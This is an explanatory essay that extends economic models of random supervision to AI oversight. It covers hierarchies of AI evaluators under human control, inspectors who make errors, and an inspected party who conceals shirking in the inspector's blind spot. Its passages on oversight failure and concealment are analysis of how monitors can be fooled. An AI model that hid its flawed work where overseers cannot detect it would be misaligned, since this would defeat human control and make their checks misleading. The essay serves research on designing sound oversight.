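# Random supervision when the inspector cannot judge the work

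## What does the random-supervision result say, and what does it assume about the inspector?

Random supervision means checking a subordinate's work at times, or on cases, that the subordinate cannot predict. Tax audits and unannounced factory inspections work this way. Nobody has time to check everything, but a person who cannot predict the checks has a reason to do all the work properly.

Calvo and Wellisz (1978), in *Supervision, Loss of Control, and the Optimum Size of the Firm*, studied organisations in which supervisors watch workers, higher supervisors watch the supervisors, and so on up to an owner. They found that if employees cannot tell when somebody is monitoring them, slackness need not build up from layer to layer, however tall the organisation grows. This random-supervision result has a new use now that developers of artificial intelligence (AI) let some AI systems judge the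 work of others and look for ways to keep a few humans in charge of the whole. Whether the result carries over to AI depends largely on the premise that whoever checks a piece of work finds out the truth about it. That premise may not hold when human experts check the strongest AI systems.

The inspector is whoever checks a piece of work and passes or fails it, and the top inspector is the one nobody else checks.

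### Loss of control in tall hierarchies

The economic question behind this work was what stops firms from growing forever. Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, answered that those at the top lose control as layers of management are added. A manager can oversee only so many people, so a growing firm has to add layers, and some of what the top intended gets lost at each one. Williamson drew on the psychologist Bartlett's experiments, in which people passed a story or a picture along a chain. In one experiment, eighteen people copied a drawing of an owl in turn, each working from the previous copy, and the last copy was recognisably a cat.

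*Incentives in Hierarchies* (Mookherjee 2009) sets out the simplest version of the model, in which each layer of management yields only a fixed fraction of the output it should, and the fractions multiply. If each layer yields 90 per cent, ten layers yield about 35 per cent. The wage bill per production worker does not fall in proportion. Beyond some number of layers, adding another costs more than it brings in, and the firm stops growing.

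Williamson assumed the fraction rather than deriving it, and Mookherjee points out that its source stays unexplained. Shirking is an obvious candidate. A manager may not bother to watch his subordinates, who notice and shirk in turn, and so on down the hierarchy. Calvo and Wellisz modelled this and concluded that the height of the hierarchy does not limit the firm's size if employees cannot identify the times of monitoring, but may limit it if they can.

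### The model, step by step

Holmstrom and Tirole (1987) give a simplified version in *The Theory of the Firm*. Each employee either works or shirks. Working takes effort equivalent to losing g in money. His superior has n subordinates and cannot check them all, so each is checked with probability p = 1/n. Each employee receives a wage w unless the superior catches him shirking.

An employee who works ends up with w − g for certain. One who shirks ends up with w if no check comes, which happens with probability 1 − p. He therefore works if w − g is at least (1 − p)w, and this simplifies to

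wp ≥ g.

The lowest wage that satisfies the condition is g/p, or gn. With five subordinates, a superior must pay each of them five times their cost of effort. Four-fifths of that wage is rent, meaning pay above the minimum that would make the job worthwhile to the employee. Wide spans of control are expensive because each additional subordinate makes checks on the others rarer, which raises everyone's wage.

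The firm can only take away the wage, and this limit matters because if it could fine a shirker a thousand times g, one check in a thousand would keep him working and supervision would cost almost nothing. Holmstrom and Tirole rule this out by assuming limited liability, which means a person caught shirking can lose his pay but faces no further punishment.

Now add the layers. Suppose an employee, together with everyone beneath him, brings in a profit P before his own wage. For a production worker P is simply his output. A superior over n such employees pays each of them gn and keeps n(P − gn). The best choice of n is P/2g, and putting that back in gives

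P′ = P²/4g.

P′ is what the superior brings in before his own wage, so the same calculation applies one level higher with P′ in place of P. P′ exceeds P exactly when P is greater than 4g. If production workers bring in more than 4g, the amount exceeds 4g by a wider margin at each higher level; otherwise, it doesn't exceed 4g at any level.

Take g = 1 and an output of 10 per worker. (The fractions of people do no harm; read them as averages.)

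| Layers below the top person | Direct subordinates of the top person | Production workers | Total output | Profit left at the top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 50 | 25 |
| 2 | 12.5 | 62.5 | 625 | 156.25 |
| 3 | 78.1 | 4,883 | 48,828 | 6,104 |

With two layers below the top, 62.5 workers produce 625. Paying the workers 5 each takes 312.5, and paying the 12.5 managers 12.5 each takes 156.25, which leaves 156.25 as profit. The table still shows something like Williamson's leak, since each new layer halves the share of output that reaches the top as profit. But each new layer also more than doubles output, so the owner always gains by adding one.

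When output is 3, the same formulas give the opposite result. The best span and the wage are both 1.5, so the superior keeps 2.25, less than the 3 he could have made by doing the production work himself. Adding another layer would reduce what he keeps to about 1.27. The best firm size is therefore either one member or unlimited, depending on output.

Holmstrom and Tirole call this all-or-nothing answer "not very satisfactory" and warn that it is very sensitive to the assumed link between the number of subordinates and the chance of a check. They find the pattern of wages more interesting. In the model, managers earn more than workers, and higher managers earn more still, although everyone is identical and all jobs are equally hard. The model is useful for showing that shirking alone does not have to accumulate as a firm adds levels of management, not for forecasting how large firms become.

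The original paper has a more general set-up and, in Mookherjee's account, a different proof. Effort there is a fraction of the working week. Supervisors divide their time equally among their subordinates, and the more time each subordinate gets, the more likely the firm is to learn his true effort. If it does, it pays him for the fraction he worked. Otherwise it assumes he worked full time and pays him accordingly. Calvo and Wellisz take the span, wage and effort that are best for an owner who supervises production workers directly, and repeat them between every pair of neighbouring layers. Supervisors have the same tastes as workers and face the same odds of a check, so they work just as hard. If the owner does better by supervising one layer of workers than by producing alone, profit then grows without bound as layers are added.

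The proof fails if employees know when the supervisor will be watching, because they then work only at those times. The firm would then need five weeks of supervision every week to get half a week's work from each of ten people. The supervisors would need to be watched for just as long, and so on up to the owner, who has only one week of time each week.

Later economists tried to make the model more realistic, and the result mostly held. Mookherjee describes two variants in which firm size stays unbounded under plausible conditions. In Datta (1996), the firm judges supervisors by the output of the workers under them. In Tsumagari (1999), supervisors with overlapping territories cross-check each other's reports. Qian (1994) found a limit, but only by letting each supervisor's slackness reduce revenue directly, in addition to affecting his subordinates. Mookherjee objects that this extra loss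 is as unexplained as Williamson's.

### Where the assumptions enter

The simplified argument needs six assumptions, and each enters at a definite step.

1. Employees cannot predict the checks. Otherwise p would be one during a check and zero the rest of the time, and nobody would work in between.
2. Liability is limited. This puts w, and nothing larger, on the left of wp ≥ g, and it is why rare checks cost money.
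3. A check reveals the truth. The condition uses this twice: a shirker who meets a check loses w for certain, and a worker who meets one keeps w for certain.
4. Supervisors report what they find. Pay depends on the report, so a false report upsets the same comparison in the same two places.
5. Supervising is a job like any other. It costs the same g, and anyone who makes the effort does it properly. Without this the step from P to P′ would not repeat unchanged from level to level.
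6. The person at the top works. In the model, shirking at any level brings shirking at every level below it, so the chain of checks has to start from somebody whose effort is not in doubt.

The third assumption, in Holmstrom and Tirole's wording, is that checking reveals the subordinate's activity "without error". Calvo and Wellisz's own version, as Mookherjee describes it, is slightly weaker. Their supervisor may learn nothing, possibly even after watching for a very long time, but anything he does learn is true. Neither version includes an inspector who looks carefully and still forms a false belief.

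The sixth assumption also differs between the original paper and Holmstrom and Tirole's version. Holmstrom and Tirole simply assume that the person at the top works, "presumably" because labour or capital markets give him a reason to. In the original, he is an owner who has a fixed amount of time for supervision and collects the profit. Mookherjee also reports that the original paper explicitly assumes honest reporting. Holmstrom and Tirole discuss honesty only after presenting the model, as a separate difficulty.

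### Diligence, honesty and competence

A top inspector who "does his job" must look at the work (diligence), recognise bad work when he sees it (competence), and truthfully report what he saw (honesty). These requirements are easy to confuse because in everyday supervision they are usually met together. For example, a foreman who walks the floor needs no special skill to see who is asleep.

Auditing research separates them better. DeAngelo (1981), quoted in Simunic and Stein's *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing* (1986), defined audit quality as the market's estimate of the probability that an auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it. Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, in *Measuring Audit Quality*, count this among the field's two most cited definitions. The literature review *External Audit Quality* links it to the auditor's competence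 and independence. To discover a breach, an auditor has to examine the account and recognise that something is wrong. The chance that bad work comes to light is therefore the chance that the inspector looks at it, times the chance that he then recognises it as bad, times the chance that he then reports it. For a superior with five subordinates in Holmstrom and Tirole's model, these probabilities are 1/5, 1 and 1.

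Economists have much to say about the first number. The hierarchy of wages and checks exists to keep supervisors diligent. For the person at the top, Alchian and Demsetz had earlier proposed that the monitor keep whatever profit is left after everyone else is paid.

They have also studied the third number. Holmstrom and Tirole distinguish hard evidence, which others can verify, from soft evidence, which rests on the supervisor's word. A supervisor whose pay depends on the failures he records may overstate them. One remedy is to give him a fixed number of rewards and penalties to hand out, so that he has less to gain from distorting his findings. Tirole (1986) analysed a supervisor who takes a bribe to suppress what he found, and showed how a firm can pay him enough to make disclosure worthwhile. But in Tirole's model, as Mookherjee presents it, the evidence is always either correct or missing,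 so the supervisor can hide the truth but is never wrong about it.

The second number has had much less attention in this line of work, and it is not obvious that incentives can raise it much. DeAngelo argued that large audit firms deliver better audits because they have more clients to lose if a deception comes out, so their future fees serve as a kind of bond. This is a plausible reason for honesty, but Simunic and Stein complain that the connection between the size of the bond and the probability of discovering a breach is "very vague". That vagueness seems hard to avoid in the short run. An auditor with a lot at stake will spend more hours on the accounts and may hire better people, but if nobody on his staff understands the transactions, the extra hours will not find the fraud.

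DeAngelo's definition also covers only breaches. But an inspector can fail good work as well as pass bad work, and random mistakes of both kinds change the condition wp ≥ g in ways that need a separate calculation.

### AI evaluators as a hierarchy

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines scalable oversight as research on supervising AI systems that may be better than their supervisors at most of the skills a task requires. One approach is recursive evaluation, in which AI evaluators assess the work of other AI systems and other evaluators assess those evaluators, with humans at the top of the hierarchy.

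*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes an early version. Humans give feedback on a system's behaviour, and a reward model learns from that feedback to score behaviour in their place. An AI system trained this way then helps the humans evaluate a second system that does a harder task, the second helps with a third, and so on. For instance, a person judging a novel written by an AI system could have assistants summarise the plot, check the grammar and trace how the characters develop. The scheme relies on the assumption that, for many tasks, evaluating a result is easier than producing it. A recent survey, *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), describes such arrangements as hierarchies of reward models that ultimately depend on human judgement.

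Leike and colleagues make the comparison with a firm themselves. They imagine a company in which each manager, up to the chief executive, only has to evaluate his direct reports, and suggest that it could solve problems that no single human could even evaluate quickly. This requires every employee to be "very competent". Calvo and Wellisz address a different problem, since their employees can all do the job and only need a reason to do it. Leike and colleagues leave open whether mistakes at one level grow or die out at the next.

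*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025), a theoretical study, suggests that the links in a chain of supervision can be weak. It analyses a chain in which trusted models oversee a stronger model, which then becomes the trusted overseer of a still stronger one. The study treats oversight as a game between unequal players and measures their ability in Elo points, the rating system used in chess. At a gap of 400 points, oversight succeeded an estimated 51.7 per cent of the time in debate, 13.5 per cent in the deception game Mafia, 10.0 per cent in a task involving backdoors in code and 9.4 per cent in a wargame, and the rates fall further for stronger systems. These figures are extrapolations from four games, not estimates for any real laboratory. Still, overseers in this analysis often fail simply because they are outmatched, whereas a correctly paid supervisor in Calvo and Wellisz's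 chain never lets the next layer down.

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, know of no documented case in which a leading AI laboratory uses such protocols in production. But there is already pressure to check only a sample of AI work. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least three-quarters of their new code, and Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm human reviewers long before its difficulty does. If they are right, the random-supervision result helps with the more urgent problem, volume, because random checks can spread scarce attention over a great deal of work. It does not help with difficulty. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) combines both problems in its question about the span of control, which is how many AI agents one human expert can oversee without undue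 fatigue or too many errors. In Holmstrom and Tirole's model, a wider span makes checks less frequent but does not make each check less accurate.

One difference between scalable oversight and the economists' firm is who is most competent. Williamson assumed that superiors are normally more competent than their subordinates, and Calvo and Wellisz assumed that everyone is equally competent. Scalable oversight deals with organisations whose most competent members are at the bottom.

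The other difference is what the inspector sees. In the model he observes effort, and it takes no expertise to tell whether an employee is working or idle. A human who checks an AI evaluator usually sees only its verdict on some piece of work, perhaps with reasons. Signs of effort would not settle much even if he had them, because an evaluator can process every line of a long proof and still pass a false one. To find out whether the verdict is right, he has to judge the underlying work, which he gave to the evaluator because there was too much of it or it was too hard. Datta's variant, in which the firm judges supervisors by what their workers produce, is closer to this situation, but units of output are much easier to assess than the soundness of a proof.

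Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, states the limit formally. An inspector's verdict depends on what he perceives, so he has to give the same verdict to two cases that look the same to him. A pass from an inspector whose perception is too coarse for the task also looks exactly like a pass from an adequate one. Certifying the inspector requires a sharper inspector, who is open to the same doubt, and Mahran concludes that this regress has no privileged end point. Calvo and Wellisz could end their chain of supervisors with an owner, who has every reason to check the work because he keeps the profit. But if a sound proof and a subtly broken one look alike to the owner, he will pass both, however much he stands to lose.

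## How much of the result survives an inspector who makes random mistakes?

Most inspectors fall somewhere between the owner who passes sound and broken proofs alike and the supervisor who never errs, and two rates describe where. When an inspector checks work, his hit rate, h, is the share of bad work he rejects, and his false-alarm rate, f, is the share of good work he rejects. The difference, D = h − f, is his discriminating power.

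A perfect inspector has a D of 1. An inspector whose verdict carries no information, such as one who passes everything, fails everything or tosses a coin, has a D of 0. Being strict does not guarantee a high D. An inspector who fails 95 per cent of bad work and 85 per cent of good work has a D of only 0.1, while a more lenient one who fails half of the bad work and none of the good has a D of 0.5. D is negative if an inspector fails good work more often than bad.

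In this section, the inspector's mistakes are random, meaning a shirker cannot choose a kind of bad work that the inspector is especially likely to miss.

### The incentive condition with errors

Holmstrom and Tirole do not work out this case, so the following derivation extends their model and is not a published result. It drops only their assumption that a check reveals the truth.

An employee who works now loses his wage w if his superior checks him and wrongly fails him, which happens with probability pf. On average he ends up with w(1 − pf) − g. A shirker loses his wage only if the superior both checks him and recognises what he sees, so he ends up with w(1 − ph). Working is at least as good as shirking if

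wpD ≥ g.

The only change from the original condition is the factor D = h − f, the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. Raising f by 0.1 therefore weakens the incentive exactly as much as lowering h by 0.1. With n subordinates and p = 1/n, the lowest wage that works is gn/D. A superior with five subordinates, a hit rate of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1 has to offer each of them 6.25g, while a perfect inspector would have to offer 5g.

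Now add the layers, first with f = 0. A superior whose subordinates each bring in P keeps n(P − gn/D). His best span is DP/2g, and what he brings in is

P′ = DP²/4g.

Adding a layer is profitable if P is greater than 4g/D, instead of 4g as before. The rest of the random-supervision result is unchanged. If production workers bring in more than the new threshold, profit grows without bound as layers are added, even though every inspector makes mistakes.

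With g = 1 and an output of 10, as before, D = 0.5 gives a threshold of 8. Profit at the top rises from 10 to 12.5, 19.5 and 47.7 as the firm adds one, two and three layers. This growth is far slower than under perfect inspectors, where profit reached 6,104. With D = 0.3 the threshold is 13.3, and profit falls to 7.5 with one layer and 4.2 with two, so the owner would do better to work alone. The break-even value is D = 0.4.

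The best wage is P/2 whatever D is, but a superior with poorer judgement supervises fewer people. At D = 0.5, he has 2.5 subordinates instead of five and checks each twice as often, which exactly makes up for each check being half as informative.

False alarms lower the threshold, because the firm keeps the wages it wrongly withholds. The threshold falls from 5 to about 4.75 at h = 0.9 and f = 0.1, and from 20 to about 15.7 at h = 0.6 and f = 0.4. It would be odd to count this as an advantage, because a real firm that fails good work will often throw it away or redo it, and the model leaves out that cost. If the firm gives the withheld wages away, the simple formula holds for any f.

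### When judgement gets worse towards the top

A constant D is a generous assumption for AI oversight, where the work to be judged may get harder from layer to layer. So let D₁ be the discriminating power of those who check production workers, D₂ that of those who check the first supervisors, and so on upwards. Measure profit in units of 4g. Each new layer then squares the profit and multiplies it by that layer's D. Taking logarithms turns the squaring into doubling, and after some rearrangement profit grows without bound if

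ln(P/4g) > ln(1/D₁)/2 + ln(1/D₂)/4 + ln(1/D₃)/8 + …

If D is the same in every layer, the right-hand side adds up to ln(1/D) and the condition is again P > 4g/D. But the sum can also stay finite when D falls towards zero. If each layer's D is a fixed fraction r of the one below, starting at r, the right-hand side is 2 ln(1/r). With an output of 10, growth then survives if r is above about 0.63. The table gives one case above that value and one below it.

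| Layers below the top person | D of the top person's checks (r = 0.7) | Profit at the top (r = 0.7) | D of the top person's checks (r = 0.6) | Profit at the top (r = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 10 | none | 10 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 17.5 | 0.60 | 15 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 37.5 | 0.36 | 20.3 |
| 3 | 0.34 | 121 | 0.22 | 22.1 |
| 4 | 0.24 | 874 | 0.13 | 15.9 |

At r = 0.6, the model again has a most profitable firm size, with three layers below the owner, much as Williamson expected. Profit rises with each of those three layers, so someone who saw only those additions would not see the limit.

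The r = 0.7 column is harder to believe. By the tenth layer D is below 0.03, barely better than guessing, yet the firm is still growing. This happens because the formula gives a mistake in the first layer a weight of one half and the same mistake in the tenth layer a weight of about a thousandth. Profit squares at each step, so the firm has an enormous surplus to pay for mistakes by the time judgement becomes very poor. This tolerance depends on the assumed link between span and checks that Holmstrom and Tirole warned about, and it should not be applied to AI. There is no reason to think that the value of an evaluation system squares each time a developer adds a layer of evaluators. The model also gives the top inspector's judgement the least weight, which makes it a poor guide to an arrangement meant to keep humans in control at the top.

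If the inspectors at some layer cannot distinguish good work from bad at all (D = 0), wpD is zero for every wage, so no wage gives the people below them a reason to work. In the model, everyone further down then shirks too, and no amount of profit from other layers can change this. This result doesn't depend on explosive growth.

### More checks and heavier penalties

Two remedies suggest themselves when an inspector's judgement is poor, and neither of them replaces it.

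One way to compensate for an inspector's mistakes is to check more cases. In the condition wpD ≥ g, coverage (p) and judgement (D) multiply, so more checking can make up for worse judgement until every case is checked. A perfect inspector who checks one case in ten gives employees the same incentive as an inspector with a D of 0.1 who checks every case. The second inspector does ten times the work and cannot check any more. If his D falls to 0.05, the wage must double to maintain the incentive. If it falls to zero, even checking every case gives employees no incentive.

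The other remedy is to punish harder. Suppose an employer can impose a fine F on anyone who fails a check, in place of withholding a wage. The condition is then FpD ≥ g, and the smallest fine that works is g/(pD). With a perfect inspector the employer never has to collect the fine, which is why supervision would then cost almost nothing. With false alarms he does collect it, and from people who did their work. An honest worker pays the fine with probability pf, so he expects to lose

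pf × g/(pD) = fg/D.

An honest worker's expected loss doesn't depend on the probability of a check, so making checks rarer and fines larger only concentrates the loss on fewer people. For an inspector with h = 0.9 and f = 0.1, the expected loss is 0.125g. For one with h = 0.6 and f = 0.4, it is 2g, twice the cost of the effort the scheme was meant to secure. If this second inspector checks one case in a thousand and g is 1, the fine is 5,000, and four honest workers in ten thousand pay it.

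An employer has to raise basic pay by fg/D to keep honest workers in the job. If these workers care only about their average income, the fines they pay cover the raise and the employer loses nothing. Workers who dislike risk will want a larger raise. Holmstrom and Tirole note that if monitoring mistakes are possible, an extreme aversion to very low incomes would rule out heavy punishment, just as limited liability does.

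### Wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals

Economists who study law enforcement arrived at the same factor D from another direction. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, consider police who stop drivers at random and test them for alcohol. The test may read too low, so that a drunk driver goes free, or too high, so that a sober one pays a fine. A driver who cares only about averages breaks the law if his gain from doing so exceeds

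(1 − a − c) × p × fine,

where a is the chance of a mistaken acquittal and c the chance of a mistaken conviction. Since a is 1 − h and c is f, the bracket is D.

Acquitting the guilty weakens deterrence. Convicting the innocent does too, a less obvious effect that Polinsky and Shavell credit Png (1986) with first emphasising. Deterrence depends on the difference between what people can expect if they break the law and what they can expect if they obey it. A wrongful conviction makes obeying the law less attractive, so it narrows that difference as much as a wrongful acquittal does.

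In a footnote, Polinsky and Shavell assume that the bracket is positive, meaning that the guilty are more likely to be found liable than the innocent. Few people would dispute this for a blood-alcohol test, but it is the open question when a human judges the work of a system that knows more than he does.

*Accuracy in the Determination of Liability* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1992) examines why reducing error is worth the expense and how it changes the best probability and size of sanctions. In the extended model, an employer who raises D from 0.4 to 0.8 can halve the number of checks at the same wage. If D stays low, it isn't clear that he should check more. Polinsky and Shavell point out that errors have two opposite effects on the best level of enforcement, because the authority needs more checks to achieve a given level of deterrence but gets less from each one.

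Changing how strict the inspector is may not help either. A higher standard of proof protects the innocent but presumably lets more of the guilty go, so f and h both fall, and D can rise or fall. Better evidence can lower f and raise h.

Lando and Mungan (2018), in *The effect of type-1 error on deterrence*, object that the equivalence of the two errors assumes innocent people face judgement as often as guilty ones. If a court acts only after harm has occurred, and lawful behaviour seldom causes harm, few innocent people come before it and its false-alarm rate matters less. The objection is weakest for random supervision, because an unpredictable check falls on good and bad work alike. But it would apply to a developer who reviewed an AI evaluator's verdicts only after something had gone wrong.

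An earlier version, *The Effect of Type-1 Error on Deterrence* (2015), also covers mistakes about who committed an offence. A person may go to prison for somebody else's crime whether or not he obeys the law, so this risk gives him no direct reason to break it. In a firm, blaming people regardless of their work raises h and f by the same amount and leaves D unchanged.

False alarms can also make people too cautious. Polinsky and Shavell describe a result by Craswell and Calfee (1986) that when people choose how careful to be, rather than only whether to comply, they often take excessive precautions to avoid a wrongful verdict. Kaplow (2012), in *On the Optimal Burden of Proof*, studies how fear of mistaken sanctions discourages harmless or useful acts. An employee under an erratic inspector might avoid good work that could look suspicious. The extended model leaves this out because its employees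 can only work or shirk.

### What people do when the inspector errs

Png's equivalence holds for people who care only about average gains. Rizzolli and Stanca (2012), in *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence*, argued that for risk-averse people, wrongful convictions weaken deterrence more than wrongful acquittals do. A wrongful fine takes money from someone who has gained nothing from crime, while a wrongful acquittal leaves the same amount with someone who is richer by what he stole. If an extra euro matters more to the poorer person, the wrongful fine has more influence on the decision to steal. They suggested that wrongful convictions may also do more damage because people may mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain, and because a rule that punishes those who follow it may stop guiding behaviour.

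An experiment with 192 students in Milan tested this with a theft game. Each participant had 10 euros and could steal another 10 from an anonymous partner. Every decision was checked. In the basic version the checks made no errors, and thieves paid a 10-euro fine but kept what they had stolen, so theft brought no gain. In three other versions, half of the thieves escaped the fine, half of the honest participants were fined, or a quarter of each group was wrongly judged. In all three, thieves were 50 percentage points more likely to be fined than honest participants (D = 0.5), so stealing earned 5 euros more on average than honesty.

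In the first study, 48 participants played every version. With error-free checks, 29.2 per cent stole. The share rose to 81.3 per cent when half of the thieves escaped, 86.5 per cent when half of the honest participants paid, and 77.1 per cent when the errors were mixed. The fall in D mattered much more than the kind of error that caused it, and the difference between the first two kinds was only marginally significant. That difference was larger in the second study, in which 144 participants each made a single decision. In that study, 75.0 per cent stole when thieves could escape and 91.7 per cent stole when honest participants could pay.

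Rizzolli and Stanca then changed the starting endowments so that stealing brought the same gain in expected utility, the measure that allows for risk aversion, under both kinds of error, and the asymmetry disappeared. Among participants who started with nothing and could escape the fine, 94.4 per cent stole, close to the 91.7 per cent above. Among those who started with 20 euros and might pay wrongly, 77.8 per cent stole, close to the 75.0 per cent. Risk aversion was therefore enough to explain the difference, and they found no sign that loss aversion or the authority of the rule added to it.

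Markussen, Putterman and Tyran (2014), in *Judicial Error and Cooperation*, found even less asymmetry. Their 390 economics students in Copenhagen divided 20 points between a private account and a common pool, and paid a fine for every point they kept. Each point in the pool returned 0.3 points to each of five group members. At the higher of two fines, 0.8 points per point kept, contributing earned more than keeping as long as the checks made no errors, and participants contributed 17.3 points on average. The researchers then introduced wrongful fines or wrongful escapes with a probability of 25 or 50 per cent. Contributing would still have earned more only with D above 0.875, and even the lower error rate reduced D to 0.75.

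Errors cut contributions by 23 to 42 per cent across all treatments. The two kinds of error did equal harm except in one of the four treatments, where wrongful fines did more. Participants in nearly all treatments also earned less than they had at the start of the experiment, before sanctions were introduced, so a sufficiently inaccurate inspector can be worse than none. That finding depends on the high error rates and on the fines being lost to the group. But contributions didn't collapse when the incentive condition failed, which suggests that people have reasons to cooperate that the model leaves out.

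The workplace evidence points more towards an asymmetry. Marchegiani, Reggiani and Rizzolli (2016), in *Loss averse agents and lenient supervisors in performance appraisal*, define a supervisor's accuracy as one minus the sum of the two error rates, which again is D. Participants in their experiment did a task for piece-rate pay and then said whether they would accept each of three contracts: one without errors, one with a severe supervisor and one with a lenient supervisor. Failing to reward people who deserved it reduced effort significantly more than rewarding people who didn't. Marchegiani and colleagues attribute this to loss aversion, for which Rizzolli and Stanca had found no evidence in the theft game, but say regret aversion would predict the same pattern.

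These were laboratory games with small stakes, and participants knew the error rates they faced, which employees rarely do. In all the experiments, inaccurate checks weakened incentives. Whether false alarms weaken them more than misses do is unsettled, but there is another reason to avoid false alarms. Rizzolli and Saraceno (2013) accept that the two errors reduce deterrence equally and show that they have opposite effects on costs. Similarly, in the fine calculation above, an inspector with h = 0.5 and f = 0 and one with h = 1 and f = 0.5 both have a D of 0.5, but honest workers expect to lose nothing under the first and g under the second. The students in Copenhagen were willing to pay to replace wrongful fines with wrongful escapes, though no more than the difference in their expected earnings would justify.

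### Several inspectors

If one inspector is unreliable, an organisation can ask several to look at the same work and go by the majority. Whether this helps depends on whether their mistakes are independent.

If inspectors have h = 0.6 and f = 0.4, each has a D of 0.2. If their errors are independent, a majority of three fails bad work with probability 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648 and, by the same calculation, fails good work with probability 0.352, so D rises to about 0.30. This is the arithmetic of Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, and D approaches 1 as the number of inspectors grows.

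At the other extreme, inspectors share all their errors, so they always vote unanimously and D stays at 0.2 whatever the panel's size. The middle column of the table assumes that in half of the cases the inspectors share a single impression, which is as reliable as one inspector's verdict, and that in the rest they judge independently.

| Inspectors per case | D, independent errors | D, errors shared in half of the cases | D, all errors shared |
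|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| 25 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| 101 | 0.96 | 0.58 | 0.20 |

The middle column cannot exceed 0.6, because adding colleagues does not improve results in the half of cases where they all see the same thing.

Even with independent errors, a panel is an inefficient way to create incentives. Three inspectors add 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 to the total of pD across employees if they each check a different case, but only about 0.30 if they all check the same one. As long as some work goes unchecked, the organisation gets more deterrence by spreading its inspectors out. Panels become useful for deterrence once every case already gets a check, or sooner if false alarms are costly. In the calculation with fines, a majority vote of three inspectors cuts the honest worker's expected loss from 2g to about 1.2g, and a majority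 vote of 25 cuts it to about 0.2g.

An employer can get a similar benefit from one inspector by waiting for many checks before acting. If the inspector's mistakes on different pieces of work are independent, an honest employee will fail about 40 of 100 checks and a persistent shirker about 60. A cut-off at 50 failures will separate them nearly every time. But an employee who knows the cut-off can shirk once his failures are safely below it.

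Errors from lapses of attention, or from inspectors happening to look at different pages, are likely to be independent, but errors from missing knowledge are more likely to be shared. Ten reviewers who never learned why a certain kind of proof fails will all pass it, and ten copies of one AI evaluator share the same training. Three inspectors with unrelated errors and a combined D of 0.30 do better than 101 who all make the same errors. If each inspector's D is zero, a majority of any size also has a D of zero. If it is below zero, adding independent votes makes the panel worse, because the majority becomes more likely to prefer the bad work.

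## What if the inspected party knows what the inspector cannot detect?

The calculations so far apply when an inspector's mistakes are random. In that case, an inspector who misses one piece of bad work in five gives every employee the same reason to do the job properly. But an inspector may have a blind spot, a kind of bad work that he systematically fails to detect. If all the pieces he misses are of that kind, and employees know what it is, they can limit their bad work to it, and his average detection rate hardly matters.

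Tax evasion is a well-documented case. Tax authorities audit people at random, and some of the evasion their auditors missed was later discovered in other ways.

### Paying to be harder to catch

In the standard economic model of tax evasion, which Allingham and Sandmo published in 1972, a taxpayer hides some of his income, and either the authority finds out and fines him or he keeps the unpaid tax. *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution* (Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues, 2025) adds the option of paying a fixed cost to make detection less likely, for example by moving income offshore or running it through a complicated business structure.

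Write y for his true income, e for the income he hides, t for the tax rate, s for the fine per dollar of evaded tax and k for the cost of concealment. Let a be 1 if he conceals his evasion and 0 if he evades openly. He chooses e and a to maximise

(1 − p(a)) × u((1 − t)y + te − ka) + p(a) × u((1 − t)y − ste − ka),

where u is the value he places on the money he ends up with, and each extra dollar adds less than the one before. The chance of detection, p(a), is the chance of an audit times the chance that the auditor then discovers the evasion. Concealment lowers it. Guyton and colleagues remark that earlier work implicitly set the auditor's chance of discovery to one, just as Holmstrom and Tirole did for a superior's checks.

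In this model, people with high enough incomes conceal their evasion. The cost k is fixed, so it becomes negligible relative to a large income, while the benefit of a lower chance of detection grows with the amount evaded. This result holds only if the share of income people want to hide does not fall toward zero as they get richer, and if penalties do not already deter all evasion.

The model also implies that more enforcement can increase concealment. If open evasion becomes easier to detect but concealed evasion does not, open evaders are more likely to be fined, and some of them will pay to conceal their evasion instead. Guyton and colleagues offer the model as an aid to intuition, and their data do not isolate the effect of audit rates on concealment.

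In an invented example, an employee gains 25 by shirking and loses 100 if his superior catches him. A check exposes open shirking with probability 0.8, and good work always passes. The employee can conceal his shirking, which reduces his gain by 10 and lowers the probability that a check exposes it to 0.1. If the superior checks a share q of all cases, the employee gains on average 25 − 80q from open shirking and 15 − 10q from concealed shirking.

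| Share of cases checked | Average gain from open shirking | Average gain from concealed shirking | Employee's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 21 | 14.5 | shirk openly |
| 10% | 17 | 14 | shirk openly |
| 20% | 9 | 13 | conceal |
| 31.25% | 0 | 11.9 | conceal |
| 50% | −15 | 10 | conceal |
| 100% | −55 | 5 | conceal |

Open shirking stops being worthwhile at a checking rate of about 0.31. A superior who thought his hit rate was 0.8 would check at that rate and expect honest work. But concealed shirking becomes better than open shirking at one check in seven, and it remains better than honest work even when the superior checks every case.

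His records would mislead him too. Suppose he has 1,000 such employees. At a checking rate of 10 per cent, he makes 100 checks and catches 80 shirkers. When he doubles the rate, he makes 200 checks and catches 20. All 1,000 employees are still shirking, and each now spends 10 on hiding it, but the fall in the number caught makes it look as though the extra checks have nearly eliminated shirking.

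Heavier penalties can deter concealed shirking in this example. If every case is checked, the penalty has to rise from 100 to 150 before concealed shirking is no longer worthwhile, and at a checking rate of 0.31 it has to rise to about 480. But if the inspector also fails one good piece of work in ten, he fails good work at the same rate as concealed shirking, so his checks cannot distinguish the two. The concealer then comes out 15 ahead of the honest employee, whatever the penalty and however frequent the checks.

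A test of the inspector on ordinary bad work might not reveal this. If one bad piece in twenty happens to fall in his blind spot, his measured hit rate is 0.765. That rate no longer applies once employees can choose where their bad work falls.

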